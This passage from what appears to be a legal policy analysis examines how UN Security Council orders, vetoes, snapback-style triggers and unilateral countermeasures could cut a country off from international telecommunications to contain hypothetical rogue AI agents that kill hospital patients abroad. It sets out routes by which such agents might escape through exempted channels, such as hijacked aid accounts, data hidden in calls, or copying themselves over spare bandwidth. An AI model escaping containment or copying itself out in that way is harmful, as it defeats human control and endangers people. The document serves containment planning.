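OHCHR also considered Articles 34 and 35 of the ITU constitution, which some governments have cited as authority for shutdowns. It said these articles apply subject to human rights law, and suggested that ITU members consider revising them to make this explicit.

A cut-off to contain rogue agents would clearly have a legitimate aim, especially if the agents were killing people. Necessity would be harder to prove. The government would have to show that blocking only the suspect data centres would not be enough, and it might have little evidence of that in the first few hours.

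The demand for advance notice conflicts with containment because notice would also warn the agents. Prior approval can be quick if a judge is on call and can hear the government in private. In 2020, after a long shutdown in Kashmir, India's Supreme Court required the authorities to publish shutdown orders and established a system of review. OHCHR cited this as an example of judicial control, though it noted criticism that the reviewers were not independent of the government. Similar requirements, with independent reviewers and a deadline of a few days, would be a reasonable substitute for advance notice in an emergency.

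OHCHR asks telecommunications companies to take all lawful measures to prevent shutdowns and to exhaust the legal remedies available in their own country. That is sensible advice when a government wants to silence protesters, but if every carrier with a link to the host state followed it during an attack by rogue agents, some links could stay open for days while courts considered the cases. National laws could let companies challenge a shutdown order while requiring them to obey it in the meantime.

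### Do findings about domestic shutdowns apply to a cut-off from outside?

The UN's criticism of shutdowns grew out of cases in which governments disconnected their own people, often during protests, elections or conflicts. According to Vodafone, campaigners recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most in any year so far. At a special session in 2026, the UN Human Rights Council criticized Iran's nationwide shutdown (UN Watch, *The situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026). A government that turns off the internet to hide a crackdown has a different motive from one that does so to stop an attack on foreign hospitals.

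Much of OHCHR's reasoning, though, concerns the effects of a shutdown, such as patients losing contact with their doctors and businesses losing their customers. These effects depend little on who gives the order. OHCHR's definition of a shutdown covers measures by "a government" and does not specify that it must be acting against its own population.

In *Unilateral sanctions in the cyberworld* (2022), Douhan, the UN's special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions, examined restrictions that states impose from outside without Security Council authorization. Douhan argued that depriving a whole population of internet access or online services violates many rights and discriminates by nationality, and that no good intention justifies it. Douhan accepted that the Charter lets the Council respond to dangerous activity online, and did not examine domestic shutdowns. Neither Douhan nor OHCHR assesses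 a cut-off that the Council orders against a foreign country.

It is also unclear whose rights a government must respect. The covenant protects people within a state's territory and jurisdiction, but if France closed its links to a host state, it would affect people outside French territory. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that human rights duties apply abroad only where a state physically controls territory or a person. A minority thought they also apply where a state controls whether someone can exercise the right in question. CCDCOE's *Scenario 24*, an analysis of an internet blockage, supports the minority view. That view would protect people in the host state, but governments have not generally accepted it, and a lawyer could not safely rely on it.

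This disagreement matters less than it seems, because every international link has users at both ends. A student in Paris whose parents live in the host state is certainly within France's jurisdiction and has a right to receive information from across the border. Zargari's *Internet Access in Wartime* notes that the European Court of Human Rights held in *Autronic* (1990) that freedom of expression also covers the means of transmission and reception. That case concerned a Swiss company that wanted to receive Soviet television by satellite. France would therefore have to justify the cut-off to people in France. This would be much easier than justifying a shutdown of the whole internet, because the student would lose contact with only one country.

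The findings thus apply in part. OHCHR's categorical rule against blanket shutdowns is an influential interpretation but does not bind states, and the covenant contains no absolute ban. Its Article 4 lets a government suspend freedom of expression in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, as far as the situation strictly requires. Necessity and proportionality are still the right tests, and they favour an order as narrow and short as containment allows. An express order from the Council for a complete interruption would probably still prevail over the covenant under Article 103 of the Charter.

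Evidence of harm is also relevant to proportionality. Hutchins (2020), in *Safeguarding Civilian Internet Access During Armed Conflict*, cites an estimate that a short shutdown in a highly connected country costs up to $23 million a day for every 10 million people affected. At that rate, 14 days would cost a country of 30 million up to $966 million. An outside cut-off might cost less because domestic networks would keep working, but many local services depend on computers abroad. Hutchins reports that when a broken cable cut internet service to the Pacific islands of Saipan and Tinian, flights stopped and cash machines failed.

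### Aid, emergencies and embassies

The Security Council's standing humanitarian exemption applies to asset freezes, so it would not cover a communications cut-off. Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022 by fourteen votes with India abstaining, permits payments, goods and services needed for humanitarian aid or basic human needs, even where a UN asset freeze would otherwise forbid them. The exemption also applies to future asset freezes unless the Council decides otherwise, according to the United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2664 (2022), Security Council Approves Humanitarian Exemption to Asset Freeze* (2022). The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) stresses that the resolution did not create a blanket exemption across all UN sanctions.

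Suppose the Council froze the host government's assets and suspended the country's telecommunications in the same resolution. Resolution 2664 would let an aid organization pay a local hospital, but the organization's bank might have no working link to send the payment over. The drafters would need a separate exemption for the communications that aid depends on. They could reuse the list of permitted organizations from resolution 2664, but would have to add hospitals, pharmacies and perhaps their foreign suppliers.

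They would find little wording on communications to copy. El Kadouri (2024), in *Wavering resolutions*, a study for the digital rights group Access Now, reviewed 340 Council resolutions and found that they paid little attention to internet shutdowns. One exception was resolution 2720 of December 2023, which recognized that civilians in Gaza needed telecommunications. It did not demand that anyone restore the connections, and it set no deadline.

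Emergency calls should stay open too, consistent with the priority the ITU gives safety messages. Diplomatic traffic needs its own exemption because embassies in the host state have a treaty right to communicate with their capitals. The Council would also want to keep talking to the host government, if only to learn whether it had shut down the agents. UN staff in the country would need a connection for the same reason. American sanctions on Russia are a small precedent because they exempt the UN's official business from some prohibitions.

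### Neighbours that depend on the host state

Some countries receive much of their internet service through a neighbour. In 2011, damage to a cable in Georgia left most of Armenia offline for several hours. If a host state carried a neighbour's traffic in this way, isolating the host could also disconnect the neighbour, even if that neighbour had no rogue agents and no part in the dispute.

In the CCDCOE scenario, a government facing protests orders its networks to stop exchanging traffic with other countries, although it knows that a neighbour relies on one of those networks. Most of the neighbour's population goes offline, and its hospitals, banks and police can do much less. Its electricity grid and air traffic control keep working because they use internal connections.

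CCDCOE concludes that the first government violates the neighbour's sovereignty by unintentionally interfering with its inherently governmental functions. That is debatable, because the government has only closed its own links, and Article 35 of the ITU constitution expressly lets it suspend transit, though it must notify other states. CCDCOE also considers liability for cross-border harm, which would not require a breach of law, but accepts that states have not settled whether this applies to harm without physical damage.

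A neighbour would have an even weaker claim against states that obeyed the Security Council, because they would be carrying out a binding order that the neighbour, as a UN member, would also have to obey. Its main protection would be Article 50 of the Charter, which gives any state facing "special economic problems" because of the Council's measures a right to consult the Council about a solution.

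Article 50 lets affected states consult the Council but does not promise compensation. After the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, twenty-one states, including Jordan, asked for help under the article. The Council's sanctions committee appealed to donors on their behalf, but no government had to pay. Consultation would also be slow to help a country whose hospitals had just lost their connections.

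The resolution could deal with dependent neighbours directly. Suppose country N gets 80% of its international capacity through host state H and the rest by satellite. Cutting H off completely and at once would leave N with only 20% of that capacity, which it would have to ration. The Council could instead order states to stop H's own traffic at once but keep N's transit circuits open for 48 hours while other governments arranged more satellite capacity. This would protect N better than Article 50 would, but it would leave equipment in H connected to the world for two more days.

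### Every exemption is a possible way out

During the Kashmir shutdown, India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, asked how he could cut off communications between militants and their leaders but keep the internet open for everybody else. Governments that wanted to contain rogue agents would have the same problem, probably in a worse form. India said it abstained on resolution 2664 because terrorist groups had posed as humanitarian organizations to exploit exemptions. Capable agents could do this by breaking into the accounts of real humanitarian organizations.

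| Channel kept open | How agents might use it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Imitate a caller's voice, or hide data in the sound | Voice only, through exchanges with human staff |
| Embassies and UN offices | Steal accounts, or get help from a complicit government | Listed sites with their own satellite equipment |
| Aid organizations and hospitals | Hijack accounts or forge requests | Named staff and strict limits on data |
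| Technical teams | Hide code in the files that teams send abroad | Inspection on isolated computers |
| A neighbour's transit | Take over equipment in the host state | Encrypted circuits and a short deadline |

Hutchins proposes marking humanitarian traffic online with a protected digital emblem, as a red cross marks an ambulance. The emblem could help operators that want to obey the rules if it is hard to forge. It would not stop an agent that had taken control of a hospital computer authorized to use the emblem.

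Limits on capacity may be more useful, because an agent needs far more data to copy itself than to send an instruction. If its files take up one terabyte, sending them over a one-megabit-per-second connection would take about three months, much longer than a 14-day suspension. The same connection could carry several phone calls at once, or many text messages. But a hundred such connections could transfer the files in less than a day, so the limit would have to apply to the country's total outgoing traffic. It also would not stop short instructions from reaching copies already running abroad.

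This affects what a government can honestly claim is necessary. If the aim is to stop agents from copying themselves out of the country, the government could probably leave narrow channels open for calls, medical messages and aid payments, and closing them would be hard to justify. If the aim is to block every instruction, even a text message is a risk, but so is a note or storage drive carried across the border. An order that interrupted only telecommunications wouldn't stop people from carrying these, and a complicit government could send a drive in a diplomatic bag, which other states are not allowed to open.

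Someone would also have to decide cases the resolution did not foresee. During the sanctions on Libya, the Council let a committee approve humanitarian flights, but a surgeon who needs a scan from abroad cannot wait for fifteen delegations to decide. The resolution could instead let each government open a small channel immediately and report it within a day to the committee, which could close it. Some governments would be careless with that power, and a mistake by any one of them would be enough for the agents.

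## How a veto would block an order

National laws and exemptions matter only if the Security Council adopts an order, and any of its five permanent members can prevent that. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A veto is a permanent member's vote against a substantive draft that has at least nine votes in favour.

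### Counting the votes

In June 2025, fourteen Security Council members voted for a draft resolution demanding a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, but it failed because the United States voted against it, according to UN Geneva's *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza* (2025). A draft with only nine supporters passes if the other six members abstain.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
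|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza ceasefire, June 2025 | 14 | 1 (United States) | 0 | Vetoed |
| Experts to monitor sanctions on Iran, September 2026 | 11 | 2 (China, Russia) | 2 | Vetoed |
| Russian draft on Western Sahara, October 2026 | 3 | 1 | 11 | Too few votes |
| Invented example | 9 | 0 | 6 | Adopted |
| Invented example | 8 | 0 | 7 | Too few votes |

A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, although "concurring votes", read literally, might mean that all five have to vote yes. The Council has never applied the phrase that strictly, and the International Court of Justice endorsed its practice in the 1971 opinion on Namibia. South Africa had argued that the Council's request for that opinion was invalid because two permanent members, Britain and the Soviet Union, had abstained. The judges answered that the Council had consistently adopted resolutions despite voluntary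 abstentions, and that UN members had generally accepted this.

A permanent member that disliked a cut-off could therefore abstain and let it pass, but it would then have to close its own links like every other UN member. If all five permanent members abstained, nine of the ten elected members could still adopt the order.

Any seven members can also defeat a draft by withholding their support. News reports sometimes call these defeats vetoes. Dawn reported that the United States had vetoed a Russian draft on the fighting in the Middle East in March 2026, but only four members supported the draft, so it would have failed anyway.

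The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda. One permanent member could not stop the other fourteen members from meeting to discuss rogue agents, but it could block any order they tried to issue.

### Could a permanent member veto its own isolation?

Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 52(3), on settling local disputes through regional bodies. The requirement does not extend to Chapter VII, as Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) points out. A permanent member could therefore lawfully veto an order to isolate it, even if the agents were running in its own data centres.

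The great powers insisted on the veto deliberately. At San Francisco in 1945, China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States declared that they could not be expected to take on duties in such a serious matter because of a decision they had not agreed to. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the veto's critics that they could go home and say they had torn up the Charter, and then tore up his copy. The veto also had a purpose beyond self-interest, because trying to coerce a great power could start the kind of war that the UN existed to prevent.

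Even within Chapter VI, members rarely follow the rule. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and one scholar's count of sixteen failures between 1952 and 1990. The Namibia opinion also makes the rule easier to avoid, because the judges held that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. A permanent member can insist that the matter is only a "situation".

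The rule might still have a modest use. Other members could propose a separate resolution under Chapter VI, recommending that the permanent member admit foreign investigators to its data centres. If the Council recognized a dispute, that member would have to abstain. The recommendation would not be binding, but the member would find a refusal harder to defend after fourteen governments had asked for access.

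### Vetoes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 permanent members cast four vetoes. The United States blocked two drafts on Gaza, and Russia blocked two amendments to a resolution on Ukraine. In 2026 there appear to have been five vetoes by the end of October, on three drafts:

- On 7 April Russia and China blocked a draft on security in the Strait of Hormuz, which had eleven supporters, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).
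- On 17 September the same two blocked a draft to keep UN experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran, as reported in the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).
- On 30 October Russia blocked an American draft on Western Sahara, reports Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*.

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, lists 320 public vetoes up to 7 April, so the three cast since then would bring the total to 323. Russia and the Soviet Union account for about half of them. France and Britain have not cast a veto since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking condemnation of the US invasion of Panama.

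Members mostly avoid voting on drafts that they expect to fail, so these totals do not show the odds that a cut-off order would pass. Those odds depend more on which country the order would isolate.

### Four possible host states

Suppose rogue agents have killed hospital patients abroad, and thirteen or fourteen Council members are ready to isolate the country where the agents are running.

If the target country is a permanent member of the Security Council, it will almost certainly veto the order. Russia has repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions on its own conduct in Ukraine. A permanent member that had lost control of the agents might conceivably want foreign governments to close their links, and would then vote for the order or abstain. But it would be quicker to close its own gateways and ask other governments to help.

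If the host is a permanent member's close ally, a veto is likely but less certain. Vetoes blocked 58 draft resolutions between 2000 and September 2025, according to *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025). American vetoes on the Palestinian question account for 17 of these and Russian vetoes on Syria for 18, together 60% of the total. In most of those votes, though, the ally's conduct did the permanent member little direct harm. Rogue agents might attack the permanent member too, in which case it might agree to abstain if the order were narrower, or if its own engineers could join the technical team inspecting the data centres.

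A permanent member with citizens or investments in the host state has more specific interests to protect, so its objections are easier to meet. Concern for Americans in Southern Rhodesia contributed to the 1970 veto. Britain, France and the United States, which had strong economic ties with South Africa, jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. Yet in 1977 they accepted a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa, which cost them much less than a general trade ban would have. Such a member might accept a cut-off that exempted its citizens.

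A permanent member's investments in the country could also make the cut-off less necessary. If its companies owned the suspect data centres, it could tell them to shut the computers down, provided their local staff could comply. It would have a fairly good argument for trying this before the Council disconnected the whole country.

The last possibility is a host state with no protector, which the Council would probably find easiest to isolate. Even then, a permanent member might veto the order for unrelated reasons. In January 1997 China vetoed a plan to send military observers to Guatemala, largely because Guatemala had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. China did not object to the peace agreement the observers were to monitor, and it let a similar resolution through ten days later. Ten days would be a long delay during an outbreak of rogue agents. Some recent statements by permanent members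 suggest that one might also object on principle to the Council giving orders about AI.

The countries easiest to isolate would be those with the fewest allies, which are not necessarily those where the agents are most dangerous. Much of the world's advanced computing power is in the United States and China, so a large outbreak could well begin in a country that could veto an order to cut it off.

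### What a threat can do before the vote

A permanent member can often stop or weaken a draft by privately telling its sponsors that it will vote against it. Diplomats call this the "pocket veto". Security Council Report notes that it is very hard to document, since a draft usually becomes an official document only when its sponsors reasonably expect the Council to adopt it. The threat can also be implicit, as in 1999, when NATO governments did not seek the Council's permission to bomb Yugoslavia because they expected Russia and possibly China to refuse.

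For a cut-off, small changes of wording could remove most of the legal effect:

| Sponsors' wording | Possible wording after a veto threat | What the sponsors lose |
|---|---|---|
| "Determines" that there is a threat to the peace | "Expresses concern" about a situation likely to endanger peace | The finding that Article 39 requires |
| "Decides" that all states shall suspend telecommunications | "Invites" states to consider suspending them | The duty to act, and priority over other treaties |
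| All traffic, including transit | Traffic from three named data centres | Containment of agents that have already moved |
| A technical team "shall have" access | Access with the host state's consent | A reliable way to check whether the agents are still running |

The sponsors might reasonably accept the third change, since a narrow binding order would harm fewer people and could be enough in the first hours. The first two would leave them with a non-binding political appeal. They would then have to decide whether passing a weak text was worth more than making a permanent member veto a strong one in public.

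A public veto can be useful because it ends negotiations that might otherwise last for days, and other governments then know to stop waiting for the Council. But it also commits the vetoing government to its position, when private talks might have persuaded it to abstain.

### A debate after every veto

A veto leads to a debate in the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat and none has a veto. Resolution 76/262, adopted without a vote on 26 April 2022, requires the Assembly's president to call the debate within ten working days, unless the Assembly is already dealing with the matter in an emergency special session. The vetoing state gets an early place on the list of speakers. It does not have to explain its veto, although up to early 2026 every permanent member that had cast such a veto chose to speak. Britain, France and the United States were among the resolution's 83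 sponsors.

By August 2026, the Assembly had held fourteen of these debates without adopting a resolution in response to a veto, according to the updated version of United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024). It held another on 1 October, about the Iran vetoes. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), China's representative said there that his country had voted no to uphold "a correct sense of right and wrong", and he blamed the United States for the dispute.

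That debate took place ten working days after the vetoes. In an emergency involving rogue agents, the same delay would use up two weeks, as long as a short emergency suspension might last. The Assembly can meet sooner if its members wish, but the debate would still not override the veto. The prospect of a debate might deter a permanent member with a weak excuse from using its veto, because its diplomats would soon have to defend the vote to countries whose hospitals were under attack.

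### Promises not to use the veto

Two older initiatives ask states to limit how they vote in the Security Council. France and Mexico propose that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support the proposal. A separate code of conduct, supported by 130 states, commits every signatory not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Among the permanent members, only France and Britain have accepted the code, and only France supports the proposal it made with Mexico.

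The two permanent members that accepted the code had not cast a veto in the twenty-five years before it appeared, so their promise changed little. China, Russia and the United States, which cast all the recent vetoes, have made no such promise.

The pledges also may not cover attacks by rogue agents. Genocide requires intent to destroy a group, and crimes against humanity require a person who knows their acts are part of an attack on civilians. A government that used the agents to attack civilians might meet these definitions. But if the agents acted for nobody, a permanent member could argue that there was no atrocity crime and that its pledge did not apply, even if thousands of people had died.

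The permanent members could make a new pledge not to veto a suspension of up to 14 days once an agreed technical panel had reported that agents in a country were causing deaths abroad. The pledge would be voluntary, and a government could break it when it mattered most. It would still be much easier to obtain than an amendment to the Charter, which two-thirds of UN members would have to ratify, including all five permanent members.

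### The Iran snapback

Permanent members can also agree in advance to reverse the effect of a later veto. They did this in 2015, when Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In return, the Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed on Iran since 2006. Western governments wanted to be sure the sanctions would return if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new ones.

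Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) dealt with this through what diplomats called the "snapback":

1. A state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it believed was "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
2. The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a draft to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
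3. If the Council did not adopt the draft, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

A permanent member could thus restore the sanctions by vetoing continued relief, but it could not use its veto to protect Iran, because the sanctions would return without a vote.

The United States tried to use the mechanism in 2020, two years after it had left the deal. It argued, in a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that the resolution gave it a fixed right to do so, whatever it had done about the deal since. Most Council members disagreed, and the attempt failed. The dispute might not have arisen if the drafters had specified whether a state that left the deal could still use the mechanism.

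On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and Britain notified the Council that Iran was not keeping its commitments. On 19 September, the Council voted on a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief. UN Press's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. With only four votes in favour, the draft would have failed even without a veto, but any one of the Western permanent members could have blocked it alone.

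Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and resolution 2231 by six months to allow more diplomacy. The Council rejected this on 26 September by the same margin, according to CGTN (2025). The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of 27 September, when it was still evening in New York. This probably explains why the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives the date as the 28th and other accounts give the 27th.

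### Why Russia and China rejected the result

Russia's ambassador said before the September vote that the Europeans had no legal, political or procedural reason to use the mechanism. He accused them of skipping the deal's dispute procedure and of imposing illegal sanctions themselves, according to UN News (2025). China blamed the United States, saying that US withdrawal and economic pressure had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification.

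The wording mostly supports Britain. Paragraph 11 depends on what the notifying state "believes", and paragraph 10 only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedures first. Russia's argument has some basis because under the deal, which the Council annexed to the resolution, a complaining state is expected to describe its efforts to exhaust those procedures. The Europeans could answer that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020. China's point that the Americans broke the deal first is a serious argument about fairness, but the trigger in the resolution does not depend on who was at fault for the collapse.

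Russia also argued that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear issue left the Council's agenda at the same time, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). But under paragraph 9 of the resolution, it would not expire if the old sanctions had returned, so Russia's conclusion holds only if the snapback was invalid.

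The disagreement hampered monitoring of the sanctions. Their return revived a panel of experts, but the Council never approved the members the Secretary-General proposed. When the United States tried to extend the panel's mandate in September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the draft. The sanctions remain in force, according to the Associated Press, but they have no UN monitors and two permanent members deny that they exist.

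Non-compliance would be a bigger problem for a communications cut-off than for an embargo on missile parts. An embargo can do some good even if two suppliers ignore it, because the target may have to pay more or accept worse parts. But if two large countries kept carrying a host state's traffic, the agents there could still reach almost any computer in the world through them.

### Could the Council adopt a trigger for rogue agents?

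The Council could probably adopt a similar trigger in advance. For example, it could decide that if agents in a country cause deaths abroad, all states shall suspend telecommunications with that country for 14 days, starting 24 hours after a notification, unless the Council decides otherwise. A permanent member that wanted the suspension to go ahead could then veto any attempt to stop it.

Resolution 2231 only partly supports this. The snapback restored measures that the Council had already imposed on a named country that had accepted the deal, whereas a trigger for rogue agents would create new measures against a country not yet identified. Under paragraph 27, the deal's provisions should also not be considered precedents for any other state. That paragraph does not prevent the Council from copying the method, but governments that opposed the trigger would quote it.

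Thirty days would be far too long for an outbreak, but resolution 2231 also contains a similar mechanism with a shorter deadline. Under paragraph 16, recommendations on certain nuclear-related trade with Iran took effect unless the Council rejected them within five working days. Nothing in the Charter would prevent the Council from setting a 24-hour deadline.

A more difficult legal objection is that Article 39 requires the Council itself to decide whether a threat to the peace exists. If one government's notification were enough to isolate a country, the Council would in effect have handed that decision to the notifying government. The Council could partly avoid this by deciding in advance that a precisely defined kind of incident is a threat, much as it did for the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 2004. The government would then only report that such an incident had happened. Somebody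 would still have to verify the report, preferably a technical panel named in the resolution.

Who may trigger a disconnection is just as important. If any one state could do it, a government could disconnect a rival on a false accusation, and a permanent member could then veto every attempt to reconnect it before the 14 days were over. If all five permanent members had to agree, the trigger would add almost nothing to an ordinary vote. A reasonable compromise might require a report from the technical panel and notifications from any five Council members, so that no single government, including a permanent member, could start or block a disconnection.

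The Council would need nine votes and no veto to adopt the trigger, so each permanent member would have to support it or abstain. The Council adopted resolution 2231 unanimously, but after long negotiations, and that resolution concerned one country's nuclear programme. A trigger for rogue agents could also apply to the permanent members, so the United States and China, which have the most data centres, would probably refuse it.

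Exempting the five permanent members would make agreement easier, but the trigger would then apply only to the other 188 UN members. Seven elected members could defeat it by abstaining, and many would dislike a rule that could disconnect their countries but not the permanent members. A trigger with this exemption would still have some value, because AI agents that lost access to computers in a large country might move to a smaller one. Even this version is unlikely to be adopted at present, because the United States opposes international controls on AI and Russia does not want the Council to deal with the subject.

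The best time to agree would be before anyone knew where an outbreak would occur, because afterwards a permanent member might have an ally to protect. But governments seldom give up a power such as the veto to prevent an emergency they have not yet experienced.

### When one veto keeps an order alive

The veto can also keep measures in force, because an order without an end date lasts until the Council votes to lift it. Lawyers call this the "reverse veto". In the best-known example, the 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date, and American and British opposition kept most of them in place until 2003, despite growing concern about the harm to Iraqi civilians.

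Iran is now in a similar position. Without the snapback, the Council would have stopped considering the Iranian nuclear issue in October 2025. Instead the old sanctions continue indefinitely, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) explains, and Britain, France or the United States could veto a resolution to end them.

Sanctions on Mali had an end date, and Russia ended them in August 2023 by vetoing their renewal. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date and are still in force, but the panel that monitored them needed regular renewal, and Russia ended it by vetoing its renewal in March 2024. Russia complained that the Council had no process for reviewing the sanctions and was maintaining them indefinitely, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* (2024). This is a fair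 criticism of sanctions without an end date, even though it served Russia's interests.

A measure with an end date can also lapse when both sides want to keep it for a while. In October 2026 the Council had two draft resolutions on its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The American draft would have ended the mission the following April, and the Russian draft would have extended it for a year. Russia vetoed the American draft and its own received only three votes, so the mission's mandate expired the next day. A suspension of a host state's communications could lapse in the same way if every member agreed that the agents were still dangerous but they could not agree on the terms of an extension.

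In its first resolution, the Council could reduce both risks by making the length of the suspension depend partly on the technical team's findings. It might order a 14-day suspension that continues for another 14 days each time the team reports that the agents are still active, up to a limit of 84 days. Because renewal would not require a vote, a permanent member could not end the suspension early with a veto. It also could not keep the country offline after day 84 without a new resolution.

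The Council would have to name the team's members, or an organization to choose them, in the same resolution and give them a mandate for the full 84 days. Otherwise a permanent member could stop the team from starting work, as happened with the Iran panel. The resolution should also specify what happens if no report arrives on time. Ending the suspension would be kinder to the population, but a complicit host state could then end it by locking the team out. A safer rule would allow one further extension if the host state has refused access, and end the suspension if the delay is the team's fault.

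## What states could do without the Council

If a veto blocked a Council order, governments could still close their own links to a host state without anyone's permission. They would need a further legal basis only if a treaty obliged them to keep those links open, or if they wanted to disable equipment inside the host state.

### Closing links together

No general rule of international law requires one country to stay connected to another. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific duty requires it to. The same reasoning should apply to telecommunications, especially since the ITU constitution expressly lets members suspend service if they notify the others.

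Lawyers call an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation "retorsion". *Countermeasures* reprints the commentary on retorsion by the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN's body of legal experts, and gives embargoes and limits on diplomatic contacts as examples. A state that uses retorsion doesn't have to prove that the target did anything wrong, so it could close its links even to a host state that was doing its best to stop the agents.

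Forty governments could agree to suspend service at the same hour, each sending its own notice to the ITU. An act that is lawful for one state does not normally become unlawful because others take it too. Many developing countries would object, since they regard sanctions without a Council decision as illegitimate coercion. But Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, accepts that no customary rule prohibits economic sanctions as such. A sanction is unlawful if it breaches an obligation that the imposing state owes the target.

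Failing to notify other states would probably not make the suspension itself unlawful. Egypt gave no notice when it shut off its international internet traffic in 2011, but CCDCOE reports that the Tallinn experts still considered the suspension itself within Egypt's rights. The governments should send notices anyway, because doing so takes a few minutes and prevents an easy objection.

### Treaties that promise service

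The Nicaragua case also shows that a treaty can prohibit economic measures that would otherwise be lawful. The United States imposed a general trade embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, and the judges found that this broke a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. They rejected the American argument that the embargo was necessary to protect essential security interests.

The most widely shared commitments on telecommunications are in the World Trade Organization's agreement on services. Members must let one another's companies use public networks to supply the services they have opened to foreign competition, and to send data across borders for those services. A complete suspension would probably breach this duty, but the agreement has an exception for measures to protect essential security in a "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a trade panel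 applied the same words in another agreement to Russian limits on Ukrainian road and rail transit. It held that it could check whether an emergency existed, found that one did, and ruled for Russia.

An outbreak of rogue agents that was killing people abroad might well qualify, particularly if the host state was sheltering the agents. If the host state was cooperating fully, a critic could argue that relations between the governments were good and that the emergency was technical. The suspending states could then rely on a separate exception for measures necessary to protect human life, but they would have to show that a narrower measure would not have worked.

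An agreement between two countries may limit their right to suspend service more than the ITU's general rules do. Article 42 of the ITU constitution lets members make such agreements, and two neighbours might have promised to keep a shared cable running or to give six months' notice before closing it. The general right to suspend service would not clearly override that promise, because a specific agreement usually prevails over a general rule.

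European governments faced this problem in 1998, when they banned Yugoslav flights over the crisis in Kosovo. Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice. According to *Countermeasures*, the British government at first planned to give it, but then stopped the flights at once, saying that President Milosevic's government had forfeited the right to notice "on moral and political grounds" because of his human rights record. Those are not recognized legal grounds for ignoring a treaty. A government that closed a cable in the same way would need a better defence, usually that the closure was a countermeasure.

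### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of the law.

| Condition | What it would mean for a cut-off |
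|---|---|
| Prior breach | The host state has already broken an obligation owed to the state that acts |
| Demand | The acting state first calls on the host state to comply, and normally announces its plan and offers to negotiate |
| Purpose | The measure aims to make the host state comply, and ends when it does |
| Proportionality | The measure is in proportion to the injury and the gravity of the breach |
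| Reversibility | As far as possible, the acting state chooses a measure that allows service to resume |
| Protected duties | The measure involves no force and respects fundamental human rights and the inviolability of embassies |

According to Chatham House, a British research institute, the demand can be informal and action can follow immediately. In urgent cases, a state may also skip the announcement and the offer to negotiate. A foreign minister could call the host government, ask it to disconnect the data centres, and act the same evening if it refused.

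The requirement of a prior breach is much harder to satisfy. A host state owes only reasonable efforts to stop the agents. If it warned other governments promptly and did what it could but still failed, the states whose hospitals were under attack might have no wrongful act to respond to. They could still use retorsion, but they could not excuse a broken treaty as a countermeasure. An honest mistake about whether the host state had breached its duty would not excuse them either. *Countermeasures* warns that a state acting on its own assessment is responsible for a wrongful act if that assessment proves incorrect.

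The purpose condition is easier to meet when governments close links to pressure the host state than when they do so only to trap the agents, because in the second case they are not trying to make the state do anything. Governments that want to trap the agents could probably meet the condition by also demanding that the state shut them down and promising to restore service when it did, provided the demand and the promise were sincere.

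A state's response to a breach must be proportionate, and the ICJ enforced that limit in 1997. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube's water from the stretch that formed their border. The court held that the diversion was disproportionate, even though Hungary was in breach. By that standard, breaking a treaty to disconnect thirty million people would be hard to defend if the agents had only stolen files, and much easier if they were killing patients.

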